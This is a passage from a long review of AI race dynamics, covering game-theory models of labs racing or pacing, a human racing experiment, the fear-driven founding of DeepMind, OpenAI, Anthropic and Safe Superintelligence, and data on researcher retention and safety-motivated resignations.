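A firm may also believe a warning but doubt that its rival does. *Racing to Ruin* models this doubt by letting each firm think that the other might be a type that never stops. Both firms would stop at once if each were sure that the other was not this type. When trust is low enough, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, the firms may either stop immediately or race until disaster strikes. At high levels, two rational firms are unlikely to race forever. This is a reason to make warnings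 public and have rivals endorse them together, because an executive who is briefed privately learns about the danger but not what competitors believe.

Other models are more favourable to slowing down alone. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, the leading and the lagging state each have a level of catastrophic risk above which they would pause even if the other continued. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) considers players who disagree about the risk of misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. It suggests that they could disagree because they spend different amounts on safety research. In that case, the player who sees less risk might be right about its own system, and the two would need to compare their safety work as well as their opinions.

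### How much of the haste comes from rivalry

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan assumes that every laboratory's research adds to the danger, so one laboratory can reduce it by slowing down. His model covers the period between AI that can automate software engineering and AI that outperforms human experts in every field. In the model, three laboratories race through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. The 18 months and the 75% are judgements from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

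Delay helps in the model because safety research continues in the meantime. Gan asks how much one more month of delay would have to reduce the danger before a laboratory accepted it. A racing laboratory requires a reduction of 8.3%, measured in cumulative hazard (the hazard rate added up over time). This is the sum of three parts:

| Why a laboratory resists a month of delay | Reduction required |
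|---|---|
| It would receive its profits later | 0.25% |
| It ignores the losses that its speed imposes on the other two | 0.50% |
| It would have worse odds of becoming the commercial leader | 7.5% |

A rule that bound all three laboratories would remove the second and third reasons. No laboratory would gain ground on the others, and the rule would account for everyone's losses. The best such rule lengthens the period from 18 months to 69 and lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 6%.

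Gan calculated the 7.5% rather than measuring it, so it is weaker evidence that commercial rivalry drives the race than it appears. He assumed that laboratories put half of their computing power into capability research, calculated how strong the contest must be to explain this, and attributed the remainder to rivalry. He also assumed that the laboratories know about the 75% danger. If the danger is 25%, they require a reduction of only 1.7%, and the contest accounts for about 1% instead of 7.5%. A laboratory that races because it thinks the danger is small would look the same from outside as one that knows the danger is great and fears losing. A warning could change the first laboratory's behaviour, but the second would learn nothing new from it.

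The contest's share also depends on which cause is removed first. Removing the contest alone lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of what the common rule achieves. If the laboratories have already been made to count each other's losses, removing the contest adds only 39% of the total improvement. The order matters because the two causes multiply each other. A laboratory that ignores two thirds of the harm it does will run three times as much risk for any given prize. Averaged over the two orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the improvement at a danger of 75%, which makes it the larger cause, and for 44% at a danger of 25%, which is still a large share.

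In the same model, if only one of the three laboratories cuts its research to the level that the common rule would set, the other two slow down as well, from 50% of their computing power to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, a reduction about a quarter as large as the one from binding all three. The rivals slow down because the prize is large relative to what each laboratory would be worth without it. With a smaller prize, they could respond to a modest cut by speeding up.

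Adding a fourth laboratory raises the required reduction from 8.3% to 10.6%, because each laboratory has one more rival to take business from. All four then put as much computing power into research as the model allows.

### Why secrecy makes pacing harder

In the basic version of *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, each firm can see the other's capability at all times. The paper then adds a delay between building a system and releasing it. During this delay, the system is invisible to rivals, earns no profit and creates no danger.

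A firm that has promised to pace itself can now speed up in secret. If cheating takes a year to detect and *g* = 0.5, the firm gains half a year's lead in that time. Its rival can then race as well, but only at the same top speed, so the cheat keeps its lead for good. With a longer delay, the lead is larger and the threat of retaliation deters cheating less.

The more dangerous firms think the race is, the longer a delay they can tolerate. With the same numbers as before, pacing survives a delay of up to about one year at a hazard of 6%, and of almost six years at 10%. At 15% or more it survives any delay, because a firm whose rival is pacing would prefer to stay within the safety limit even if no one would ever punish it for exceeding it. Below 5%, no amount of openness makes pacing possible. Danger news and openness can therefore partly substitute for each other, because more worried firms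 don't need to watch each other as closely.

Slow detection has a similar effect in *Racing to Ruin*. A firm that stops first falls behind, and it remains in danger until its rival notices and stops too. If the rival takes long enough on average to notice, stopping first is never worthwhile, and both firms may race until disaster strikes. This can't happen in the model when each firm sees immediately that the other has stopped.

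These results seem to contradict the models of Armstrong and Emery-Xu, in which openness can add to the danger, but the models make different assumptions. In Armstrong's and Emery-Xu's, players learn how strong a rival is, but they choose only once and can't respond to what the rival then does. Fudenberg and Koh's pacing firms already know that they start level, so they have no alarming gap to discover. They use information to check whether the other firm is keeping to the bargain, and can punish it if not.

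Gan also models another kind of disclosure, in which every laboratory publishes its findings immediately. No laboratory can then get ahead, and each one's work speeds up all the others, so racing brings no advantage. In the model, this slows the laboratories as much as the common rule does. Gan cautions that real publications are late and incomplete, and that foreign rivals can read them too. Partial publication might therefore help laggards catch up without removing the leader's reason to race.

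The effect of more transparency thus depends on what a laboratory reveals and when. If a laboratory publishes a surprising test score when no agreement exists, rivals learn how close they are and may react as Armstrong described. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* suggests reports from an independent evaluator inside each company as a remedy for secrecy. These would be more useful once companies have agreed on a pace. The evaluator might then reduce the conflict by confirming that a company is keeping to the agreement without publishing how capable its best system is.

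Even information about compliance can do harm. *Racing to Ruin* shows that when a firm can quickly see whether its rival has stopped, it loses less by waiting for the rival to stop first. At intermediate levels of trust, a moderate improvement in monitoring can therefore eliminate an equilibrium in which both firms stop at once. A further improvement restores it, because a firm that stops can then expect its rival to follow almost immediately. Partly effective monitoring could therefore be worse than none, although the paper does not estimate how effective any real scheme would be.

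### An experiment in which people knew the risk

All of these models assume that players calculate correctly. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave. They paired participants recruited online and asked each to run a company in a technology race. In every round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and earned a larger immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize.

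Unsafe choices carried a known risk that the winner would suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The players could see each other's choices, progress and accumulated risk throughout.

In the main planned comparison, the 60% and 90% groups did not differ significantly. Players in both chose unsafe development about 56% of the time. Yet in a race of nine rounds, the average length under these rules, two players who were always unsafe could expect about 27 points each at a maximum risk of 60% and only 7 at 90%. Two who were always safe would each earn 59. Players' general appetite for risk, which the researchers measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, did not predict their decisions either.

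The rules partly explain this. One unsafe move in nine rounds is enough to beat a rival who is always safe, and it adds a risk of only 7% in one group and 10% in the other. A player thinking about the next move rather than the whole race would have seen little difference between the two risks.

The researchers added the 10% group after the first results surprised them. Its members chose unsafe development 64% of the time, significantly more often than the other groups in a simple comparison, but not in regressions that controlled for age, sex, nationality and attitude to risk. People from South Africa made up 69% of the 10% group, compared with 23% of the 60% group. The experiment therefore provides at most weak evidence that people become more careful when a risk rises from low to high, and no evidence that they do so when a high risk rises further.

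Players responded more clearly to each other. The regressions covered 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. In the most detailed versions, when a player's last move had been safe, an unsafe move by the rival multiplied the odds that the player would make an unsafe move in the next round by about 1.8 to 1.9. This would raise a 50% chance to about 65%. Simpler versions gave a factor of about 2.3 or 2.4.

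This finding is tentative. Fernández Domingos and Han did not plan the analysis in advance, and they warn that it does not isolate cause and effect, because each move depends on everything that has happened earlier in the race. A different type of regression, which allowed for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, gave a factor of about 1.3, just short of statistical significance. Some of the apparent imitation may therefore have occurred because both players were inclined to take risks or gradually began taking them together.

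The paper takes its title from the effect of falling behind, but the evidence for that effect is weaker and comes from another exploratory analysis. When both players had just made safe moves, the one who was behind was more likely to switch to unsafe development, but the effect was statistically significant in only one of two detailed specifications (*p* = 0.048 with the player's first move included, and 0.113 without it). Among players whose own last move had been unsafe, those who were ahead were estimated to be slightly more likely to make another unsafe move.

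The experiment also leaves out the possibility of a shared disaster, the feature that matters most in Fudenberg and Koh's model. A setback cost the winner their own earnings but did not harm the loser, so a reckless rival was a threat only as a competitor, and a player could not protect anyone else by being careful. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a follow-up in which language models play the companies, extends the game to more than two players but keeps the risk private. People might be more cautious if one player's mistake could ruin both, or they might be less cautious, since care achieves little when the other player can cause the disaster anyway. Testing this would require a version of the game with a shared disaster, in which some pairs learn halfway through that the risk is higher than they thought.

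## Laboratories founded by people who feared AI

Race models usually fix the number of competitors in advance, but fear of AI can increase that number. Some people who thought AI was dangerous founded laboratories to build it themselves, including DeepMind (2010), OpenAI (2015), Anthropic (2021) and Safe Superintelligence (2024).

### The argument for a careful builder

In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that almost certainly no one could stop humanity from developing AI. In that case, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first", and he suggested a Manhattan Project for AI. The email appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, which collects messages released through Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI or published by OpenAI itself. In a blog post the same year, quoted in Platformer's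 *Sam Altman's second thoughts*, Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

His reasoning depends on three claims: AI is dangerous, somebody will build it whatever anyone does, and the first builder will have great influence over what follows. If all three are right, careful people seem to have a duty to build it first. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gave some support to the third claim when he testified at the trial of Musk's lawsuit in 2026. According to ABC News, he said that the first company to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that surpasses humans at many tasks, would have a very big and growing lead.

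The conclusion also requires that the new laboratory not make the others hurry or take less care, and that its founders remain careful while they try to win. Altman's email discussed neither condition, and in race models an extra competitor usually does make the others hurry or take less care.

The argument is older than these companies. Eliezer Yudkowsky, probably the best-known early writer on the danger, helped found the Singularity Institute in 2000. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*, its official purpose until 2006 was to create a friendly, self-improving AI. It turned to reducing the risk from unfriendly AI only later. In a more modest version of the argument, which does not require winning, a commenter on Astral Codex Ten said that if many groups are already close to the front, at least one of them should care about making AI do what people intend. This version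 justifies keeping up with the others, but it is a poor reason to start a race.

### DeepMind

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London. Legg told an interviewer in 2011 that he considered AI the number one risk of the century. Early investors included Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn. Timelines Wiki records that both were also key funders of the first AI safety organisations. DeepMind had no obvious rival at the time, so fear of a particular competitor explains its founding less well than it explains OpenAI's.

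DeepMind and OpenAI were both founded by people who worried about AI. Google bought DeepMind in 2014 for $600 million. According to Fortune (2023), OpenAI's founders chose to set up a non-profit in response, because they feared that Google's lead could grow into a monopoly.

Hassabis also thought OpenAI was dangerous. In January 2016 he wrote to Musk that publishing AI code for anyone to use would not solve the safety problem and might increase the risk to the world. (The published email hides the sender's name, but The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) identifies him.) Ilya Sutskever, whom OpenAI had recruited from Google, told Musk that it would make sense for OpenAI to share less as it got closer to building AI, but that until then sharing everything was the right strategy for recruitment.

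### OpenAI

Musk told the court that OpenAI exists because Google's co-founder Larry Page once called him a "specieist", someone who favours humans over digital life. He said Page's attitude in a 2015 meeting had convinced him that Google was not taking the danger seriously, according to Roytburg's *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (2026). But he was describing events from a decade earlier in a lawsuit against his former partners, and his biographer Walter Isaacson dated the quarrel to 2013, according to a commenter on *OpenAI Email Archives*. OpenAI's lawyers told the jury that Musk had lost a power struggle and resented it. The jury found only that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit, sides with OpenAI in bitter feud* (2026). The verdict therefore did not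 settle who was right about the founders' motives.

The emails from the time are better evidence, and they show alarm about DeepMind. In November 2015 Musk wrote that if he really believed AI might be the biggest near-term existential threat, "then action should follow belief". He proposed naming the new laboratory Freemind, to contrast with what he saw as DeepMind's wish to put one system in charge of everything. Three months later he told Greg Brockman, another OpenAI founder, that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". In September 2017 Brockman and Sutskever wrote that OpenAI's goal was to avoid an "AGI dictatorship". They shared Musk's fear that Hassabis could create one, but had also begun to fear that Musk could, because he was demanding control of the company they planned to set up.

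Much of this fear was enmity in the race models' sense, because a dictatorship would be bad even if the AI worked as its owner intended. A warning about accidents gives rivals a shared reason to be careful, while a warning about what a rival would do with AI gives them a reason to beat that rival. OpenAI's founders had heard each warning or come to the same conclusion themselves.

Musk's money mattered most at the start. His family office counted $15.4 million in gifts for 2016. OpenAI's tax return shows about $13 million in revenue for that year, probably because some of the gifts went through another charity. The office counted $16 million for 2017, about half of OpenAI's revenue that year, before Musk stopped his quarterly donations in August. OpenAI says it raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from others over the whole non-profit period (Fortune, 2024). The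 others included Open Philanthropy, a foundation that had made AI safety a priority and gave $30 million in 2017.

The founders could not outbid Google and Facebook for researchers, so they used the mission to recruit them. Brockman wrote in February 2016 that Facebook had verbally offered one of them about $1.25 million a year, while OpenAI's founding team earned $275,000 and some Y Combinator stock. That salary included a $100,000 raise, which OpenAI gave everyone the day after its launch because Altman had heard that DeepMind was preparing massive counteroffers. OpenAI asked team members to promise personally to ignore those counteroffers.

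Fear of Google then helped turn OpenAI from a non-profit into something more like an ordinary company. Musk wrote in December 2016 that the non-profit structure might have been a mistake because it produced too little urgency. OpenAI says its progress in early 2017 made it realise it would need billions of dollars for computing. That July, Musk sent his colleagues an article about China's AI plans as another reason to change course, and Brockman proposed a for-profit company from 2018 and, eventually, a government project. Musk left the board in February 2018, after writing that OpenAI was certain to fail relative to Google. In October 2020 Altman told him that competing with DeepMind would take many billions of dollars, and that taking the money from Microsoft would require the least compromise.

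A careful developer that falls far behind has little influence, so every advance by a rival gives it a reason to relax some restriction. Brockman recognized this danger in a January 2018 email, writing that it does not matter who wins if everyone dies and that OpenAI was not willing to destroy the world in a close race. In the same email, he proposed growing from about 100 staff at the end of 2018 to 900 two years later.

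### Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence

Dario and Daniela Amodei founded Anthropic with several colleagues who had left OpenAI in late 2020 or early 2021. KTVU's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* counts seven former OpenAI leaders among the founders. Anthropic was another competitor built partly with money from people close to the safety movement. In 2022, a team from the cryptocurrency firms FTX and Alameda Research led its large second funding round, and FTX's charitable fund began paying for AI safety work.

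The litigation released the correspondence of OpenAI's founders, but nothing comparable is available for Anthropic's. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI together, which suggests that OpenAI was the rival they feared, but does not show how much weight they gave to safety, control or ambition. Coxon describes staff who think no rival would be as responsible, which is almost exactly the careful-builder argument. But that account is about Anthropic in 2026, and employees may adopt such reasoning after a company has become successful.

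Sutskever helped remove Altman as OpenAI's chief executive in November 2023, but Altman returned within days. Hinton, Sutskever's former teacher, said he was proud of him for it (Hetzner, 2024, *New Nobel Prize winner, AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton, says he's proud*). Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024 and announced Safe Superintelligence a month later with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy, who had also worked there. They promised to sell nothing until they had a safe superintelligence, but still to advance AI's capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead. Venture capital firms invested $1 billion within about three months, so by then a founder who feared AI no longer needed investors who shared that fear.

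In early 2023 Musk was also planning a new company to compete with OpenAI, which he had helped found to compete with Google. The blogger Zvi, in *AI #2*, called this the worst possible response to being frightened of AI, although he reported that Musk also objected to ChatGPT's politics.

### The case that warnings sped up AI

On 3 February 2023, Altman posted that Yudkowsky "has IMO done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He wrote that Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind get funded when few took the idea seriously, and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI (post reproduced in Smoking Robot, 2023).

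Altman may have been teasing Yudkowsky by giving him credit. Digital Wala India's *Open AI Dangerous Technology* (2023) reads the post partly as trolling, since Altman added that Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize. Yudkowsky had said that he cried alone at night after OpenAI was created. Altman also had a reason to share the credit, because a critic who helped cause the race is less able to blame the people competing in it.

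Still, his claims are specific, and other evidence partly supports them. Thiel and Tallinn funded both Yudkowsky's institute and DeepMind. Musk and Altman both read *Superintelligence*, Bostrom's 2014 book on the dangers of AI, and met him at least once in 2015, according to a commenter on *OpenAI Email Archives*. This is better evidence that warnings in general influenced OpenAI's founders than that Yudkowsky did.

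OpenAI's published research then helped other laboratories. In July 2017 Sutskever reported that DeepMind had used one of OpenAI's algorithms to teach simulated bodies to run and jump over obstacles. Six months later Andrej Karpathy, who had moved from OpenAI to Tesla, warned Musk that OpenAI might be making things worse, because Google could copy any advance and apply it on a much larger scale. OpenAI's products also forced rivals to respond. Timelines Wiki names the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 as the likely trigger for an "arms race" between OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic. Google had been developing its own chatbots but had not released one widely.

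### The case that AI was coming anyway

The founders' emails also contain much of the evidence for the opposing view. Sutskever wrote in July 2017 that the earliest and simplest ideas about neural networks had been right and had only needed modern hardware. Chip makers were improving that hardware regardless of Yudkowsky's warnings about AI. Sutskever estimated that Google's Brain team had around 100,000 graphics processors, the chips used to train AI, and that Facebook's laboratory had 15,000 to 20,000. OpenAI had 600. In January 2018 Karpathy reported that Google had submitted 83 papers to a leading conference, while the universities with the next most submissions had sent 20 to 30 each. Musk later told the court that in 2015 Google had all the money, computers and talent, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

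In 2017, Google researchers also invented the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT. Most of OpenAI's first recruits already worked in AI or had offers from other laboratories. Without OpenAI, many would have done similar work at Google or Facebook, so only part of what the recruits achieved counts as acceleration.

Defenders of these laboratories add that the founders brought safety research with them. Altman's plan in November 2015 required the board's consent before OpenAI released any technology that might endanger humanity. OpenAI's tax return for 2016 listed a new safety team among its accomplishments. In 2019 the company at first withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2, which started a debate about what laboratories should publish. Anthropic has said it had a first version of its Claude model in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. If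 so, it passed up a chance to start the public race before ChatGPT did.

Such precautions do not always last. Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week* reports testimony from Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, that Altman had claimed a later model, GPT-4 Turbo, did not need review by the company's deployment safety board. Even without the new companies, some of the safety research might have happened at DeepMind or in universities.

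### What would have happened without the warnings

Warnings about AI sped up its development only if the founders would probably not have started their laboratories without them and nobody else was about to start similar ones. The same researchers would also have to have made slower progress, or released their work later, if they had worked elsewhere.

The documentary evidence that fear of AI influenced the founders' decision is strongest for OpenAI. Altman's proposal begins with the question of whether AI can be stopped, and Musk gave fear as his reason for taking part. However, a commenter on *OpenAI Email Archives* argues that people like Musk and Altman want to do the most important thing themselves, so without the quarrel with Page they would have found some other fault in whoever was ahead. Musk's insistence on majority ownership in 2017 fits this explanation as well as it fits fear.

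Whether someone else would have founded similar laboratories depends on the year. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten, who was part of the AI-risk scene at the time, recalls that expecting any profit from AI in 2015 seemed slightly crazy and that donors probably never expected to see their money again. An independent laboratory aiming at AGI was then hard to fund without people motivated by the danger or the mission. After ChatGPT, ordinary investors would fund one. The warnings therefore probably had much more effect on the founding of DeepMind and OpenAI than on the founding of companies in 2023 and 2024.

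It is much harder to establish whether the warnings changed when these systems were built and released. Those who think the warnings made little difference must assume that Google would have released similar systems at about the same time. Google's chips and papers show that it was able to build them, but they are a poor guide to when it would have done so. In December 2018 Musk predicted, based on the same resources, that OpenAI had a 0% chance of mattering next to Google without a dramatic change in execution and resources. Microsoft then provided billions in new resources, and OpenAI released ChatGPT before Google released a similar chatbot. Google's internal plans for its chatbots between 2020 and 2022 would be more informative than the founders' emails, since they could show whether the company was months or years from a release.

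On present evidence, warnings about AI very probably changed who built advanced AI and added at least one major competitor. They probably also made the public race start sooner, but the documents cannot show how much sooner. They also do not show whether the extra safety research was worth the lost time.

### Warnings as marketing

Some critics think the founders' warnings were advertising, because a company that calls its product dangerous enough to end the world is also calling it powerful. The emails partly support this charge. Musk wrote in December 2015 that the whole point of OpenAI's launch announcement was to attract top talent, and Brockman called the moral high ground "our biggest tool". In the same message, Brockman said he and Sutskever could convince reputable people that AGI might arrive within ten years, and that those people were very eager to invest. In June 2015, Altman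 suggested holding back a public letter on AI regulation until the new laboratory was under way.

Altman was also willing to use releases against competitors. In October 2022 he told OpenAI's board that publishing a small model would make it "harder for new efforts to get funded", according to an email quoted by Willison (2026). A commenter on Ozzie's *What's going on with OpenAI's messaging* complains that Altman tends to say whatever serves his goals at the time.

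The founders expressed the same fears in private, when they had no customers to impress and little prospect of profit, and this is the best reply to the claim that their warnings were marketing. In February 2018 Shivon Zilis, an adviser to Musk, texted him that a good future was very unlikely unless someone slowed Hassabis down, a message with no obvious value as advertising. Musk also spent tens of millions of dollars on a charity in which he held no shares.

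Altman's private emails are weaker evidence of sincerity than Musk's. Altman was writing to a rich man who was known to fear AI and whose money and public support he wanted, so he had good reason to emphasise the danger. But the charge does not require anyone to have lied. A founder can believe a warning and also notice that it attracts staff, and the researchers who turned down higher pay to join OpenAI did so partly because they took its mission seriously. The founder's sincerity makes little difference to the speed of the race, since the laboratory gets the same researchers and money either way.

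## Where individual researchers choose to work

Fear of AI helped founders recruit researchers, but it does not commit those researchers to one employer. Each researcher reconsiders whether to stay as news about AI comes in. These decisions determine how much talent each laboratory has and how many people work on AI safety.

### What a researcher weighs

Laboratories pay partly in shares, and staff who leave lose any that have not yet vested (become theirs to keep). The need for computing power also keeps researchers at these companies, because anyone who wants to experiment on the most capable unreleased models usually has to work for a company that trains them. Colleagues and status matter too. New York Magazine interviewed eight former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in October 2026. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, recalled a researcher telling him that he was nobody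 now and asking who would protect him, according to a Chinese summary by 不懂经 (2026), *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？*.

Researchers also weigh how dangerous they think AI is and whether their own work makes it more or less dangerous. Suppose a researcher puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% and believes her work reduces that chance by a thousandth of its value. If an incident raises her estimate to 20%, she will think her work prevents twice as much risk, which gives her more reason to stay. The same incident gives more reason to leave to a colleague who believes his work increases the chance by the same proportion. News of danger can therefore push two equally frightened people in opposite directions, and a laboratory's staff can become much more worried without more of them leaving.

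A worried researcher inside a laboratory can stay, move to a laboratory that seems more careful, or leave for an evaluator, a government, a university or another industry. Someone outside can respond to the same worry by entering safety research, as Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, did. In an open letter to laboratory staff (Bengio, 2026), he describes playing down the danger for years because he could not face the thought that his life's work might do harm. After ChatGPT came out, he turned to reducing the risks, and in 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit that tries to build AI that is safe by design. His move increased the number of safety researchers, which does not happen when an existing safety researcher changes employers.

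### What researchers say in surveys

Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 524 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. To shape AI in the public interest, respondents had high trust in international and scientific bodies, moderate trust in most Western technology companies, and low trust in national militaries, Chinese technology companies and Facebook. A strong majority also wanted safety research to have higher priority.

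Those answers suggest that researchers judge possible employers on ethical grounds, but distrust of a company does not seem to have kept many of them from working there. Meta (formerly Facebook) hired about a fifth of the researchers and engineers who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026.

Attitudes to military work depend heavily on what the work is. Zhang and colleagues' respondents overwhelmingly opposed researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, but objected much less to work on military logistics software. Aiken, Kagan and Page (2020) put similar questions to 160 AI professionals in American industry for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Most were positive or neutral about Pentagon-funded projects, and they were more willing to take part when a project had a humanitarian use. Neither survey found a general refusal to work with the military.

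In another survey, conducted in 2022, the research organisation AI Impacts found that the typical machine-learning researcher gave a 5% chance that advances in AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe. The figure rose to 10% when the question was about losing control of advanced systems (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). The respondents were still publishing machine-learning research, so people can clearly believe there is some risk of extinction and stay in the field. But the survey could not reach anyone who had already left because of that belief.

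All three surveys predate ChatGPT's release or its effects on the job market, and none followed its respondents to their next jobs. A more useful survey would show researchers pairs of hypothetical job offers that varied randomly in pay, computing power and the employer's safety record. Their choices would show how much salary they would give up to work for a more careful employer. Repeating the survey after a serious incident would show whether news of the danger had made them willing to give up more.

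### How long staff stay and where they go

The most widely quoted figures on retention come from SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. It uses its database of professionals to help those companies recruit, so its reports also advertise its services. The data come from public LinkedIn profiles, which people fill in themselves, sometimes late or with missing dates. A profile can show that an engineer went from OpenAI to Anthropic, but not why, what either company offered, or whether the engineer's manager had forced them to leave.

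SignalFire measured the share of new employees still at each company at the end of their second year. The table also gives the yearly departure rate that would produce that share.

| Company | Still there after two years | Equivalent departures per year |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 12% |
| OpenAI | 67% | 18% |
| Meta (whole company) | 64% | 20% |

Anthropic's retention lead over DeepMind is small, and DeepMind had Google's products to sell and no comparable reputation for putting safety first. The figures are also too old to show any reaction to the events of 2026. According to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*, the Anthropic figure covers people who joined between 2021 and early 2023. The next edition, SignalFire (2026), gives no new retention rates for individual laboratories, but reports that about 9% of engineers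 leave large technology companies each year. That figure includes long-serving engineers as well as recent recruits, so it is not directly comparable, but it is not evidence that Anthropic's staff are unusually hard to lure away.

SignalFire's 2025 report also found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse, and almost eleven times more likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic. Differences in size alone would produce some of this imbalance, which commentators often read as a preference for a safer laboratory. If one company has three times as many engineers as another and 2% of each group switch, three people move to the smaller company for every one who moves the other way. A company that is hiring quickly also has more places to offer. SignalFire says that some of the imbalance was to be expected, since Anthropic was the fashionable start-up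 and DeepMind's larger, long-serving team was ready to move. It also cites autonomy, flexible working and engineers' liking for Claude, but not safety.

*Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports newer figures from Zeki Data, a British data company that used public information to track 20,900 people in research and advanced-engineering roles at ten companies. In 2025, Anthropic hired 22 such people for each one who left, OpenAI hired 5.7 and Meta hired 3. DeepMind's ratio fell from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to about 2 in the third quarter of 2026.

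These ratios partly measure growth. If a company loses a share *d* of its staff in a year and grows by a share *g*, it has to hire *g* + *d*, which is 1 + *g*/*d* hires for each departure. Zeki found that research and engineering staff had grown by about 152% a year at Anthropic, 97% at OpenAI and 27% at DeepMind. If two companies each lost 10% of their staff a year, one growing as fast as Anthropic would have a ratio of about 16, and one growing as fast as DeepMind would have a ratio of about 4. Solving the formula for *d* gives yearly losses of roughly 7% at Anthropic and 21% at OpenAI. These estimates are approximate, because the growth rates and the ratios may cover different periods, but they are close to what SignalFire's retention figures imply. Anthropic does seem to keep its researchers better than OpenAI does, but their loss rates differ by a factor of two or three, while their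 ratios differ by a factor of four.

Zeki found that 13 of the 29 people named as authors on the 2021 paper about AlphaFold2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, have left the company. The group therefore lost about 11% of its members a year, which is close to the rate for DeepMind recruits in SignalFire's data, so the departures look ordinary.

The reasons people gave for leaving DeepMind had little to do with danger. Three current and two former employees told Nolan about cash offers from Meta and Microsoft, low morale, shares in companies about to go public, and frustration with Google's position in the AI race. Others disliked tighter rules on publishing, or had joined to do research and found themselves building products. If researchers leave a company because it has fallen behind, news about AI capabilities strengthens whichever company is already ahead. Of those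 who left in the year to August, 25% went to Anthropic, the laboratory best known for caution, while 21% went to Meta and 14% to OpenAI.

None of these numbers isolates the effect of news about AI danger. Measuring that effect would require monthly departure counts from before and after an event such as the Hugging Face break-in, with safety staff counted separately. Zeki compiled its data in August 2026, only a month after the break-in and before Coxon resigned.

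### People who left and the reasons they gave

In 2024 several people who worked on safety or policy left OpenAI. Jan Leike, who had helped lead its team on controlling AI more capable than humans, wrote that safety had taken a back seat to products, and joined Anthropic. Jeff Wu, who had spent six years at OpenAI and worked on the same team, also joined Anthropic that year but has since left. According to 不懂经's summary, Wu says OpenAI justified its work by emphasising the benefits of AI and playing down the most extreme risks, while Anthropic justified the same work by emphasising the risks and relying on a story in which its competitors were evil.

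Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, tried to change the company from inside before he left in 2024. He found that its leaders listened to everyone, agreed with them and then did nothing. OpenAI made keeping his vested shares conditional on a promise not to criticise the company. He refused to sign but eventually kept the shares. Terms like these distort the public record, because someone who leaves over safety and signs cannot explain why, and so looks to outsiders like anyone else who changed jobs.

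Miles Brundage, who had led OpenAI's policy research, also left in 2024 and later founded AVERI, which aims to audit AI companies. Pamela Mishkin, who had led economic research at OpenAI, was more concerned about lost jobs and a painful transition for workers than about extinction.

Two resignations in February 2026 drew headlines about danger, although neither person clearly left over catastrophic risk. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, warned in his resignation letter that the world was "in peril". But he gave no specific reason for leaving, and said only that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned two days later over the company's advertising plans, which she feared would lead ChatGPT to manipulate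 its users.

Jacob Coxon gave more explicit reasons for leaving Anthropic. He had worked on making models more capable, at OpenAI from 2023 and then at Anthropic from May 2026. He said he decided to leave after discussing the next year's plans with Anthropic's head of research. Some people in the conversation no longer expected regulation to arrive in time, and had even less hope of international cooperation. Coxon had assumed that society would be taking superintelligence seriously by the time it was close. He was also frightened of the next models he would help to train, or of the ones after them. This time he left the industry altogether, according to BNN Bloomberg's *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026).

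Joe Benton and Josh Engels left AI laboratories but kept working on safety at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Benton had led an Anthropic team that studied how people can supervise AI more capable than they are. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) argues that competition makes every frontier company spend too little on safety, and that a company could lose control of its systems without the public ever knowing. He thinks politicians will not restrain AI while only the companies can see its most advanced forms, so he wants to show that independent checks are possible.

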